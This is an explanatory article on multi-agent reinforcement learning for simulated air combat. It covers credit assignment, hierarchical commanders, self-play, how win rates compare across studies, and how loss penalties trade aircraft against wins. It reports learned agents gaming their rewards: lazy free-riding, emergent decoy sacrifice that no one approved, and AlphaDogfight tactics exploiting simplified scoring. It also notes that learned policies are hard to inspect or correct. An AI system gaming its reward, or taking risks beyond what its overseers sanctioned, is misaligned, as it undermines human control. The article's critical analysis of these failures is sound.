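In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several simulated aircraft fight thousands of engagements, a formula scores the results, and a training program adjusts the aircraft's decision rules towards whatever scored well. Auctions and planners can divide targets only after someone has assigned a value to each target and a probability to each shot, but MARL doesn't require this. Nor does anyone have to write rules for cooperation, which may emerge with practice if it raises the score.

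### Observations, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov game. At each step, the simulated world has a state, which includes the true position and speed of every object. Each aircraft receives only an observation, its own partial view of that state. A policy, usually a neural network, converts the observation into a probability for each available action, such as turning left or firing, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one action. All the aircraft act at once. The simulator then computes the next state and gives each aircraft a reward, a number that is positive for good events and negative for bad ones.

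Training changes the policy of aircraft *i* to increase its expected discounted return:

Vᵢ = E[rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + …]

Here rᵢ(t) is the reward at step *t*, and E means the average over many fights. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a missile takes a minute to reach its target and a hit earns a reward of 10 points. At one decision every 0.4 seconds, the reward arrives 150 decisions after the shot. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the hit is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 2.2 points, at the moment of firing. With γ = 0.9, it is worth about a millionth of a point, so training would hardly reinforce firing at long range.

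### Why learning together is hard

Late rewards make learning hard even for a single aircraft. An untrained aircraft rarely wins, so if it is rewarded only for the final result, it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way, such as one for pointing at an opponent. The weights they choose for these rewards also affect how much risk the aircraft takes.

Teams also face non-stationarity, which means that each aircraft's teammates change their behavior while it is learning. Suppose two aircraft each choose the left or the right target. They destroy two opponents if they split up and one if they choose the same target. In past fights, each aircraft went left 80 percent of the time. For either aircraft, going left has therefore averaged 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 kills for the team and going right 1.8, so both switch to the right. They now attack the same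 target, because each has adapted to how its teammate used to behave.

Training also requires a way to divide rewards among the aircraft. If every aircraft receives the same reward for a kill, one that contributed nothing is rewarded for doing nothing. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this problem in a two-dimensional simulator of close-range combat. One type of aircraft was agile and carried rockets and a cannon, while the other had only a cannon, but with a longer range. When each aircraft kept its own rewards, both types earned about the same. When each also received half of its teammates' rewards, the agile type earned more, the other type earned less, and the team fought worse in evaluation. The researchers suspect that the weaker type had become a "lazy agent", relying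 on its teammate's kills for rewards.

### A critic with the full picture

Most recent systems deal with changing teammates through centralised training and decentralised execution. This approach uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the expected return from the current situation. The training program compares the critic's estimate with what followed, and if the result was better than expected, it makes the actor's recent actions more likely. The aircraft need only the actor in flight, so the critic can train on information they would not have, such as the true positions of hidden opponents.

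Suppose aircraft 1 makes the same attack in two fights. In the first, a teammate it can't see is distracting the target, and the result is worth 8. In the second, the teammate is elsewhere, and the result is worth 2. A critic limited to aircraft 1's view would predict about 5 both times, so the first result would be about 3 points above the prediction and the second about 3 points below. A critic that also receives the teammate's position would predict 8 and 2. The training program would then correctly leave aircraft 1's policy unchanged, because the difference in results came from the teammate.

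Selmonaj and colleagues compared this arrangement with two others in three-against-three fights. A single network that controlled the whole team did worse in both training and evaluation. Fully separate learners did about as well as the version with the centralised critic in training, but did worse in evaluation. The critic may not explain all of the difference, because only that version let aircraft of the same type share a network and so pool their experience.

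### Commands, lessons and sparring partners

A hierarchy reduces the number of decisions between an action and its reward. A high-level policy issues a command such as "defend", and a low-level policy carries it out until a time limit or some event ends it. If each command lasts 15 steps, the minute between a shot and a hit contains 10 commands instead of 150 actions. With three possible commands, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences, which is few enough to explore by trial and error. Gorton and colleagues found that all the high-level policies they surveyed could choose between at least one aggressive and one defensive sub-policy.

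Most designers also use a curriculum, which starts with easy opponents and moves on to harder ones. An aircraft that begins against a stationary target will score some hits by accident and can learn from them.

Choosing later opponents is harder. Training against scripted opponents typically produces behaviour that copes badly with new tactics, according to *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that pursue and evade each other. In self-play, the learner fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But if tactic A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the learner can switch between the three forever, improving against its latest opponent each time without becoming stronger overall. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness as overfitting to one opponent and forgetting how to beat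 earlier ones.

Fictitious self-play addresses this by keeping a pool of past versions and training against all of them. The learner gains little from many of those fights because the old version is too weak, so prioritised fictitious self-play picks harder opponents more often. Suppose the learner beats three past versions 95, 60 and 20 percent of the time, and the program picks each in proportion to how often the learner fails to beat it. The weights are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80, so the three opponents appear in 4, 32 and 64 percent of the fights. League play also adds opponents that have other aims or were trained in other ways.

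### A learned commander for gun fights

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) combined all of these ideas in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator models flight in three dimensions, and each team mixes F-16s with A-4s, which are older and slower. The aircraft have cannon but no missiles, because the researchers wanted to study dogfights, which long-range missiles could have made unnecessary.

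Each aircraft has three low-level policies. "Engage" tries to get behind an opponent, "attack" tries to destroy it, and "defend" tries to get away. The researchers trained these in one-against-one fights. The first opponents flew to random places, and later ones chased the learner, used a copy of its policy (self-play), or used a random mixture of the trained policies. The F-16 attack policy from the last stage won 64 percent of its duels against the version from the self-play stage and lost 15 percent. Mixed opponents probably helped, though the newer policy had also trained for longer.

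The researchers then froze these policies and trained a commander policy to choose among them. The software runs the commander separately for each aircraft, rather than once for the whole team, using data on that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest teammate. A commander trained with three aircraft on each side can therefore work in larger fights without retraining.

The researchers ran 1,000 test fights at each team size, and a team won only by destroying every opponent. For comparison, they trained a "flat" learner, a single network that controlled the aircraft directly.

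| Fight | With commander: won, drew, lost | Flat learner: won, drew, lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90%, 3%, 7% | 0%, 2%, 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87%, 4%, 9% | 0%, 5%, 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83%, 6%, 11% | 0%, 6%, 94% |

The opponents had the same trained manoeuvres but chose among them at random, attacking 70 percent of the time. The commander's 90 percent therefore shows the benefit of choosing manoeuvres to suit the situation, but not how the team would fare against opponents that also choose well.

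It's unclear how much of the difference between the flat learner and the hierarchical one came from having a commander. The flat learner's result seems to support hierarchy strongly, especially since that learner received the full state of the fight, but it also had no curriculum, league or ready-made manoeuvres, and it faced strong opponents while still learning to fly. The researchers didn't remove these aids one at a time to measure their separate effects.

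A second commander, trained with an older algorithm, won 88 percent of its three-against-three fights, almost the same as the first, but chose "attack" only 56 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the first. A pilot could not tell from the win rate alone which of the two was flying alongside.

Nothing in this design teaches the aircraft to divide up their targets, because each low-level policy reacts to the nearest opponent and each aircraft earns rewards for its own kills. In the two-dimensional study by Selmonaj and colleagues, some versions of the commander could also choose which opponent an aircraft should attack. In all eight pairs of designs that differed only in this respect, the version that could choose targets won more often, by about 8 percentage points on average. But commanders that considered three opponents did worse than those that considered two in seven of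 eight comparisons, probably because the larger problem was harder to learn.

### Learned roles at long range

Long-range combat is so hard to learn because missiles take a minute to arrive, a delay that gun fights leave out. In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained teams for two-against-two fights beyond visual range, with four missiles per aircraft. Their software represents every aircraft and incoming missile as a separate item and learns how much weight to give each one when interpreting the others.

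A high-level policy gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, and a low-level policy picks one of 12 commands, which include turning, diving, evading a missile and firing. The roles begin as arbitrary numbers and gain meaning only as the low-level policy learns to behave differently under each one, so "leader" and "supporter" are the researchers' names for patterns that emerged in training. Each aircraft keeps its role for a fixed period, which prevents rapid switching and makes its behavior more predictable to teammates. The published formula draws each aircraft's role separately, so it allows two leaders on a team.

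The method reached a peak win rate of 87 percent in training, ahead of five other learning methods. Liu and colleagues then held a tournament in which every pair of methods fought 200 times, and theirs averaged a 69.9 percent win rate. The tournament figure is more informative because it comes from finished policies fighting opponents that had also learned to fight, whereas the training figure is the highest point of a fluctuating curve.

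In a sample fight against a scripted team, the supporter drew fire while the leader flanked. Both aircraft also fired at one opponent from different angles, which the researchers call focus-fire. They describe this as emergent because no reward encouraged it, but the network was also trained to identify the most important target, with a hand-written formula supplying the correct answer. The formula favours opponents that are close and those that friendly missiles are already chasing.

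Suppose an opponent's score is its distance in kilometres minus 10 for each friendly missile in flight towards it, and the correct target is the one with the lowest score. Opponent A is 40 kilometres away with no missile after it, so it scores 40. Opponent B is 45 kilometres away with one missile after it, so it scores 35 and is the correct target. The formula therefore trained the network to give a target higher priority once a teammate had fired at it. Weapon-assignment formulas do the reverse, giving a second shot less value than the first. Either approach may be right, depending on how likely one missile is to hit, but the focus-fire clearly came partly from the designers' judgement.

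Liu and colleagues state that the aircraft act only on their own observations, but their equations for choosing roles and actions include a summary of the whole battlefield. If the trained policy needs that summary in flight, it would depend on a good data link.

### Evolving the policy

A learner can also get stuck with a mediocre tactic because every small change makes it worse. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) adds an evolutionary search to help it escape. At intervals, the program makes several randomly altered copies of the policy and has each one fight. If the best copy clearly outscores the original, the program blends some of it into the original. It also saves that copy's fights for further training, since successful fights are rare early on.

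The opponents come from a pool that starts with one expert script and gradually fills with past versions of the learner. The program rates each opponent by how often it beats the script and mostly picks those whose difficulty suits the learner's current stage.

The win rate against these opponents settled at about 90 percent. In 1,000 simulated fights against each of several other methods, the new method won more often than its opponent. The system was slow to start learning when the researchers removed the evolutionary step, and it improved more slowly when they removed the saved fights.

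### Why the win rates can't be ranked

It would be natural to line these results up and declare a winner, but the percentages measure different things.

| Study | Fight | Opponents | Condition for a win | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues, two-dimensional | 3 against 3, cannon and rockets | Trained policies chosen at random | All opponents destroyed | 63.7% |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, three-dimensional | 3 against 3, cannon | Trained policies chosen at random | All opponents destroyed | 90% |
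| Li and colleagues | 2 against 2, missiles | A pool that gets harder | More survivors at the end | About 90% |
| Liu and colleagues, training | 2 against 2, missiles | Training opponents | More survivors at the end | 87% at its peak |
| Liu and colleagues, tournament | 2 against 2, missiles | Other learning methods | More survivors at the end | 69.9% on average |

A team's win rate depends heavily on how a win is defined. Suppose a team fights 100 times. It destroys both opponents in 50 fights, finishes with more survivors in another 25 while an opponent escapes, ties 10 and loses 15. Its win rate is 50 percent if a win requires destroying both opponents and 75 percent if it only requires having more survivors.

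The first two rows come from largely the same Swiss group and use the same number of aircraft and a similar design. The later system may well be better, but the simulator, aircraft, weapons and opponents' behavior also changed, so the rise from 63.7 to 90 percent can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The two missile studies come from one laboratory in Beijing and use almost identical scenarios, but their opponents differed and neither reports testing the two methods against each other.

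A high win rate in training can even be a bad sign. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the curriculum, always against opponents of the same difficulty. It had a high win rate in training, which they attribute mainly to overfitting to a single strategy. Someone who saw only the training curves might have judged this version strong.

Two training runs of the same method can produce different policies by chance, which adds more uncertainty. Sun and Tan trained teams of two in BVR Sim, running each of two standard algorithms once. The average reward rose in both runs. They call this a check that the software works, and state that it does not show which algorithm is better or that the aircraft learned to coordinate. The two Beijing studies rank methods but report no repeated training runs.

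Repeating runs is slow. Each of Sun and Tan's runs took about 22.5 million steps, or 104 days of simulated combat at 0.4 seconds a step. The faster version of their simulator runs two-against-two fights at 57 times real time, so a single copy would need almost two days for one run. A single copy of the slower version would need about five. Their measurements of simulator speed may matter more for future comparisons than their learning curves, because a fast, open simulator makes it practical for different groups to run the same fights several times.

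### Opponents and teammates the software hasn't met

The clearest evidence of how drones handle others they haven't trained with comes from drone racing. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports on racing drones trained in simulation by several methods. With one method, four drones learned together and became almost perfect at avoiding each other. But when each of the four policies raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 percent of the course on average before crashing. Each policy had learned a racing line that fitted its three partners' lines, not how to avoid other drones in general.

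Drones raced better after league training, in which they practised against past versions of themselves and against policies from other training methods. In groups of four, they completed about 90 percent of the course. In groups of eight, twice as many as in training, completion fell to 56 percent, but they still did better than drones trained in other ways. The league policy also worked on real drones and against a human pilot. In five one-against-one races with a five-time Swiss champion, it always finished, while the champion completed 53 percent of the course on average.

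For combat aircraft, the lesson about partners may matter as much as the one about opponents. A wingman trained with copies from its own training run could have trouble working with a crewed fighter or an aircraft that runs another company's software. Racing is a less demanding test than combat in one respect, because a rival is trying to finish first rather than find the policy's weaknesses.

Research on the board game Go shows that even a very strong program can lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a self-taught program that defeats human professionals. These programs beat KataGo, although most amateurs can beat them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new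 adversaries trained after the defence was in place. The researchers consider Go a favourable case for robustness because the programs are so strong and the setting is so narrow. Air combat has hidden information and far more possible moves, so there is little reason to expect AI pilots trained in simulation to be safer from this kind of attack.

None of the air combat studies described here reports the equivalent test, which would be to stop the team's learning and then train a new opponent against it. An enemy that captured an aircraft with its software intact could train such an opponent.

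These studies also report no results against human pilots. A learned agent beat an expert pilot in a simulated duel at the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, but a duel doesn't show how a team would perform. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) describe connecting their agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people in a cockpit can fly with or against them, but they give no scores.

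Training on several types of aircraft can help too. Sun and Tan found that a policy trained on five types won 55 percent of its one-against-one fights across those types, compared with 47 percent for a policy trained only on the F-16. Even in the F-16, it won 66 percent of its fights, compared with 53 percent for the F-16-only policy. They didn't test it on a sixth type, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform in an unfamiliar aircraft.

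### Learning compared with goal reasoning

Learning mainly adds tactics that nobody wrote. The Tactical Battle Manager (TBM) could not fly a plan that its experts' templates didn't allow. The racing drones learned to block rivals, to yield when overtaking was unsafe and to allow for the turbulent air behind other drones, all without being told to. This is most valuable for teamwork, because explicit rules for collaboration are hard to write, as Gorton and colleagues note. Learning also allows most of the computation to be done before the flight. The TBM had to simulate its candidate plans while the enemy approached, whereas a trained network needs only one quick calculation for each decision.

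The drawback is that people can no longer read the rules. When the TBM turned away from an attacker, an engineer could trace the decision from the discrepancy to the expert's rule, the new goal and the predicted scores. In a neural network, the reasons are implicit in thousands of numerical weights. A hierarchy makes decisions partly traceable, because an engineer can see in a log when the commander switched an aircraft from "attack" to "defend", though not why. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest checking which distances and angles lead to each command, but leave that for later work.

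Learned behaviour is also less predictable. Many of these policies choose actions at random using learned probabilities, so the same situation can lead to different manoeuvres. Gorton and colleagues cite a survey of 25 pilots about the agents they wanted for training. The pilots considered deterministic behaviour essential for basic training and wanted agents in full missions to follow doctrine. The TBM's developers relied on established tactics for a similar reason.

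A learned policy is also harder to correct. If a commander forbids attacks from a certain direction, the TBM's briefing can exclude those plans before take-off. A learned policy might need a separate filter on its commands or retraining, which could change its other behaviour. The learned commander for gun fights also has no input for orders, so a pilot couldn't tell it to leave an opponent alone unless designers added such an input and trained with it.

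The learned systems still contain considerable expert judgement. Selmonaj and colleagues limited their commander to three manoeuvres that reflect standard tactics, and acknowledge that fixed manoeuvres may adapt poorly to new situations. Liu and colleagues wrote the list of 12 commands and the formula for important targets. The TBM's experts supplied similar knowledge, but in a form that a pilot could read and dispute before the flight.

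## How survival is weighed against winning

Any battle manager needs a rule for how much danger to accept. In a planner such as the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), the rule is a preferred safety score. In a team trained by reinforcement learning, it is part of the reward function. People choose these values, which largely determine which aircraft the software puts at risk.

### The price of a lost aircraft

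Suppose a team has a 0.60 chance of winning a fight. If one uncrewed aircraft exposes itself to distract the enemy, the team's chance rises to 0.75, but the aircraft's own chance of destruction rises by 0.4. Software that maximises its expected score compares two quantities:

gain = value of a win × 0.15

cost = penalty for a loss × 0.4

If a win is worth 10, the expected gain from exposing the aircraft is 1.5. With a penalty of 3 for losing the aircraft, the expected penalty is 1.2, so the software exposes it. Raising the penalty to 5 brings the expected penalty to 2.0, and the software holds the aircraft back. The choice changes at a penalty of 3.75. Only the ratio matters, so a win worth 100 and a loss penalty of 30 lead to the same choice as 10 and 3. A penalty of 3 against a win worth 10 means that one extra win is worth up to 3.3 aircraft, which a commander may find easier to argue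 about than a weight in a formula.

In a learned team, the discount factor matters too, because it shrinks rewards that arrive later. The aircraft is lost now and the win comes afterwards. Assume the win comes 100 decisions later, with the penalty still at 3:

| Discount factor | Gain, as valued at the moment of loss | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.36 | 1.2 | Expose the aircraft |
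| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.2 | Hold it back |

An engineer might raise the discount factor only to help the aircraft learn from missiles that take a minute to arrive, but the change would also make the team more likely to sacrifice one of its aircraft.

The software must also distinguish crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones. Suppose a crewed fighter would make better bait, raising the chance of winning to 0.80 at the same added risk. If every aircraft carries a penalty of 3, exposing the fighter nets 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the uncrewed aircraft, so the software exposes the pilot. A separate penalty of 30 for crewed aircraft would prevent this by raising the expected loss to 12. But if this win were later valued at 100, the gain would be 20, which would outweigh the expected loss from exposing the pilot. A fixed limit on the crew's risk is safer in this respect, though designers then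 have to decide what happens when every option exceeds the limit.

### What published systems count

Published systems price losses in quite different ways.

| System | What it gains from | What it pays for | Who receives the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBM in its 2017 test | Matching a goal of destroying all opponents | Casualties, which the goal said to minimise | No reward; each aircraft plans separately |
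| Selmonaj and colleagues' commander | 1 to 5 per kill | 5 per aircraft lost | The aircraft concerned |
| Liu and colleagues | Wins, kills and good attack positions | Defeats, deaths, nearby missiles and leaving the area | Wins, defeats, kills and deaths count for the whole team |
| Fu and Yang's reconnaissance drone | Approaching and reaching its destination | Entering an enemy's detection range, staying under attack too long and leaving the area | The single drone |

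The TBM's main result counted a win with one surviving aircraft the same as a win with four, so it doesn't show how well the TBM followed its instruction to limit casualties.

Selmonaj and colleagues give the commander its largest reward for a kill, 5, when the attack is from behind, and its smallest, 1, when it is from the front. The penalty for being shot down is 5. If *p* is the chance of a kill and *q* the chance of being shot down, and later rewards don't matter, an attack from behind is worthwhile when *p* > *q*, and an attack from the front is worthwhile when *p* > 5*q*.

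However, the "attack" manoeuvre that the commander calls on was trained on its own reward of up to 10 for a kill, with the same penalty of 5 for a loss. Under that reward, an attack from behind is worthwhile whenever *p* > *q*/2. Once the commander selects "attack", the layer below may therefore take risks that the commander's own reward would not justify.

Liu and colleagues don't give values for their weights, so nobody can do the same calculation for their team. They penalise an aircraft for being shot down and also for having a missile nearby, with a penalty that grows as the missile approaches. Li and colleagues include a similar penalty to make aircraft learn defensive manoeuvres. Penalising danger gives a learner far more feedback than penalising losses, because an aircraft can be in danger many times but shot down only once. However, it also discourages an aircraft from acting as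 a decoy, even if it always escapes.

### A decoy nobody asked for

In Liu and colleagues' sample fight, the supporter drew fire while the leader flanked, a tactic they call bait-and-flank. The supporter later attacked and hit a target itself. The researchers' reward function has no term for acting as bait.

A shared reward is enough to explain how this can happen. In the first example, with a penalty of 3, if each aircraft earns points only for its own kills, the decoy gains nothing when its teammate shoots down an opponent, and the added risk lowers its expected score by 1.2. Training should teach it to stay back. If the whole team receives the 10 points for a win, the decoy's expected gain is 1.5, and training should teach it to go forward.

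Early in training, one aircraft sometimes flies towards the enemy by chance while the other is on the flank, and the team wins. Training reinforces both actions, and after enough repetitions the team regularly uses one aircraft as a decoy, a tactic that no one wrote down or approved.

Whether an aircraft should risk destruction to help its team win depends on whether it still receives credit for a win after being shot down. Liu and colleagues' objective adds up each aircraft's rewards until the end of the fight, which implies that it does. Suppose instead that an aircraft's rewards stop when it is shot down, and that advancing raises its team's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.75 but raises its own risk of destruction from 0.1 to 0.5. If its survival is independent of the result, its chance of being alive to collect the win falls from 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Advancing then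 lowers its expected reward by 1.65 points from the win and 1.2 from the added risk, so it should stay back.

In these two-against-two fights, the side with more survivors wins. A team that loses its decoy but destroys both opponents therefore wins, and if each side loses one aircraft, the fight is a draw.

The sample fight supports only limited conclusions because it is a single episode against a scripted team. Liu and colleagues publish no count of aircraft lost, so it's unclear how often their supporters are lost. They had also said in advance that they hoped to see decoy tactics. They write that the supporter drew fire "deliberately", which goes further than the evidence, because an aircraft that attacks head-on will draw fire whether or not its policy has learned to draw fire as a tactic.

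A shared 10-point reward can lead one aircraft to sacrifice itself for the team and another to do nothing. The second effect seemed to occur with the lazy agent in Selmonaj and colleagues' two-dimensional study.

### The head-on attacks at AlphaDogfight

The best-known case of an AI pilot taking risks that people avoid comes from AlphaDogfight, a DARPA contest of simulated gun fights between single F-16s. Eight teams entered the final in August 2020. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built and ran the simulation, and its account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022), reports that Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the last round. Heron's agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, by 5 to 0.

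Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Pilots in training may not face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, but it also reflects a danger in real combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine. Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight* notes that the pilots present objected because the tactic broke training rules, which don't apply in an actual dogfight. The risk from debris is therefore a better objection to the tactic than the rules alone.

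Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA official in charge, raised the possibility that the agent was exploiting the simulation. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he suggested that it could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". The scoring rules offer a less mysterious explanation. They appear in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the Lockheed team's own paper. The contest's simplified gun damaged any opponent in a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft, at distances from 500 to 3,000 feet:

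damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

A shot from 1,000 feet did 0.8 points of damage a second, twice as much as one from 2,000 feet. The published rules contain no mention of debris. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, regardless of its own remaining health, so an agent that had taken 95 percent damage won as completely as one that was never hit.

The final seems to have gone much like that. In most fights, Heron's agent shot down Lockheed's in the first head-on exchange but had little health left. An air force would probably count such wins as narrow escapes.

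Still, Heron's aggression led to few losses under these rules. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron had 213 kills and 16 deaths against other programs, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If debris had destroyed the winner after one kill in five (an invented figure), Heron would have lost another 43 aircraft, and the ratio would have dropped to 3.6 to 1. The tactic also needed very precise aim, which was easier because the simulator gave every agent its opponent's exact position. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

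### How Lockheed's agent learned to break off

Lockheed's agent was more cautious. Pope and colleagues report that it lost despite scoring 7 percent more shots than Heron's agent, because it fired from farther away and each shot did less damage. It also tended to stop attacking inside about 800 feet and manoeuvre for a better position, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

Pope and colleagues suspect that their training method was to blame. They had given the aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer and give the agents more practice at shooting. An agent therefore had enough health to leave an exchange and come back later. They also hadn't told the agent how much health its opponent had left, so it couldn't tell when it was about to win.

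The reward formula they published points to another possible cause. The top layer of their agent, which chose between three learned ways of fighting, earned up to 5 points for having the opponent in its sights and lost up to 5 for being in the opponent's. The two amounts faded out at different distances:

| Distance | Damage per second in the contest | Reward for hitting | Penalty for being hit |
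|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 0.60 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

At 800 feet, a hit did more damage than at 1,500 feet but earned the agent almost no reward, while the penalty for being hit stayed the same. The rewards for the three ways of fighting shrank in the same way. Training on these rewards would favor breaking off at about the distance where Lockheed's agent did.

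Both finalists may have done what their incentives favoured. Heron's tactic fitted the contest's rules, while Lockheed's agent was trained on its own reward, which differed from those rules at the distance where the final was decided. Pope and colleagues argue that their agent could make a trustworthy wingman in situations where self-preservation matters most. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it's true that the contest never tested for this quality.

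DeMay and colleagues warn that intermediate rewards designed by experts often encourage unintended behaviour. Some designers try to prevent this in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a reward function that gives an aircraft a reward for getting close to its opponent and a final reward for destroying it, but withholds the final reward if the aircraft does so by ramming. This exception is sensible because ramming would otherwise earn both rewards, but designers can only write exceptions for behaviour they foresee.

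### What happens when the weights change

None of the studies described here trained the same team with different penalties for a lost aircraft and compared the wins and losses, although that would be the obvious experiment.

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of their agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents. In one version, the top layer was trained only with rewards for hitting the opponent and penalties for being hit. Two later versions used the same set of lower-level policies but added small penalties to the top layer's training for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low.

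| Reward for the top layer | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only | 150 | 91 | 59 |
| Hits and guidance, 3 days of training | 179 | 61 | 60 |
| Hits and guidance, 4 days of training | 184 | 58 | 58 |

The version without guidance won less but lost about as often, so it seems to have had trouble finishing fights rather than surviving them. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the versions also trained from a different mix of starting positions. The experiment varied the guidance but not the penalty for losing.

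Sun and Tan's open simulator, BVR Sim, would make the missing experiment fairly easy. It has separate weights for survival, missile evasion and the final result, and setting a weight to zero switches that term off. It can also display how much each term contributed to an aircraft's reward. With these invented results, the experiment would be useful to a commander:

| Penalty for a loss | Wins in 100 fights | Own aircraft lost in 100 fights |
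|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 75 | 120 |

Lowering the penalty from 10 to 3 adds ten wins but loses 20 more aircraft, or two per extra win. Lowering it from 3 to 1 adds only five wins and loses another 50 aircraft, or ten per extra win. A commander might well accept the first tradeoff and reject the second. Most studies report a single win rate, which doesn't show this choice.

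### The case for accepting losses

Air forces call aircraft "attritable" if they are meant to fly more than once but are cheap enough that losing some is acceptable. The main argument for building them is that they can take risks in place of people. Peter Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare at the think tank New America, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be useful as sacrificial lambs that absorb enemy ammunition and shield human pilots.

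Adding uncrewed aircraft can considerably improve the odds of survival for crewed fighters. Suppose an enemy has 12 missiles, each with a 0.2 chance of destroying its target, and fires them evenly at every aircraft it sees. Two crewed fighters alone would face six missiles each. If four uncrewed aircraft that looked the same on radar joined them, each aircraft would face two.

| | Two fighters alone | Two fighters with four uncrewed aircraft |
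|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given fighter survives | 0.8⁶ = 0.26 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Expected fighters lost | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Expected uncrewed aircraft lost | 0 | 1.44 |

On average, the uncrewed aircraft save about 0.76 of a fighter, and 1.44 of them are lost. If each costs a third as much as a fighter, in line with the official estimates for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the losses amount to 0.48 of a fighter's price, so the trade saves money even without counting the pilots' lives. At two-thirds of a fighter's price, the losses would amount to 0.96 of a fighter, and the trade would lose money and have to be justified by the pilots' lives it saves.

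The example assumes that the enemy can't tell the two types apart. If it can, it will fire all 12 missiles at the fighters, and the uncrewed aircraft will have to protect them in some other way, such as by attacking first. A decoy must therefore look valuable, which may add to its price.

### The case against

An uncrewed aircraft at a third of a fighter's price is still expensive, and replacements take time to build. A force that fought ten fights a day like the one in the example would lose about 14 uncrewed aircraft daily. At that rate, the roughly 1,000 CCAs that the US Air Force plans would last about ten weeks without replacements, even if all of them were available. A penalty for losing an aircraft that makes sense on the first day would be far too low by the ninth week, when each remaining aircraft is much harder to spare. The learned teams described here trained on one fight at a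 time, so their rewards don't reflect the value of having aircraft left for the next one.

Escalation is harder to judge. A government may send uncrewed aircraft into places where it wouldn't risk a pilot, and the other side may be quicker to shoot at them because nobody will die. Both make clashes more likely, but a government that has lost only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate. Whether the added clashes outweigh the weaker pressure to retaliate probably depends on the crisis, and a simulation of one air battle can't show which matters more.

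Software that readily risks its own aircraft may also endanger civilians. Missiles and wreckage can fall on populated areas, and a decoy that lures the enemy towards a town puts the people there at risk. None of the reward functions compared here has a term for harm to civilians, so training on them would not teach a team to avoid it.

If the formula includes a penalty for shooting down an airliner, however, cheap aircraft could be more careful than expensive ones. Suppose that waiting for a better look at an unidentified contact lowers the chance of shooting down an airliner from 0.010 to 0.001, but raises the aircraft's own chance of destruction by 0.1. If the penalty for losing the aircraft is 3, waiting adds an expected penalty of 0.3, and the software should wait whenever the penalty for shooting down an airliner is above 0.3 / 0.009, or about 33. If the penalty for losing the aircraft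 is 30, as for the crewed fighter in the earlier example, the airliner penalty has to be above 333.

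## How people direct the team and how far they trust it

People choose the goals and penalties before take-off, but a pilot who leads uncrewed aircraft also has to direct them during the fight, usually while flying another aircraft. A pilot who has to specify less can lead more aircraft, but depends more on software whose reasoning may be hard to follow.

### Five ways to give direction

In an invented engagement, a pilot leads four uncrewed aircraft. Two opponents approach from the north and one from the south, and the team has 60 seconds to commit to an attack or turn away. After 40 seconds, the southern opponent turns towards the pilot's own fighter.

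The pilot could steer each aircraft by choosing its heading, altitude and speed. At 8 seconds per aircraft, instructing all four takes 32 seconds. When the southern opponent turns, the pilot has time to redirect only two aircraft.

The pilot can direct the team more quickly by calling a play agreed before the flight. Defense News' *Tomorrow's top guns will have uncrewed jets flying in the formation* (2022) describes the US Air Force's vision of four or five uncrewed jets that carry out plays with little direction from a human "quarterback". If the play covers only the northern pair, the pilot has to notice the southern opponent's turn and call another play.

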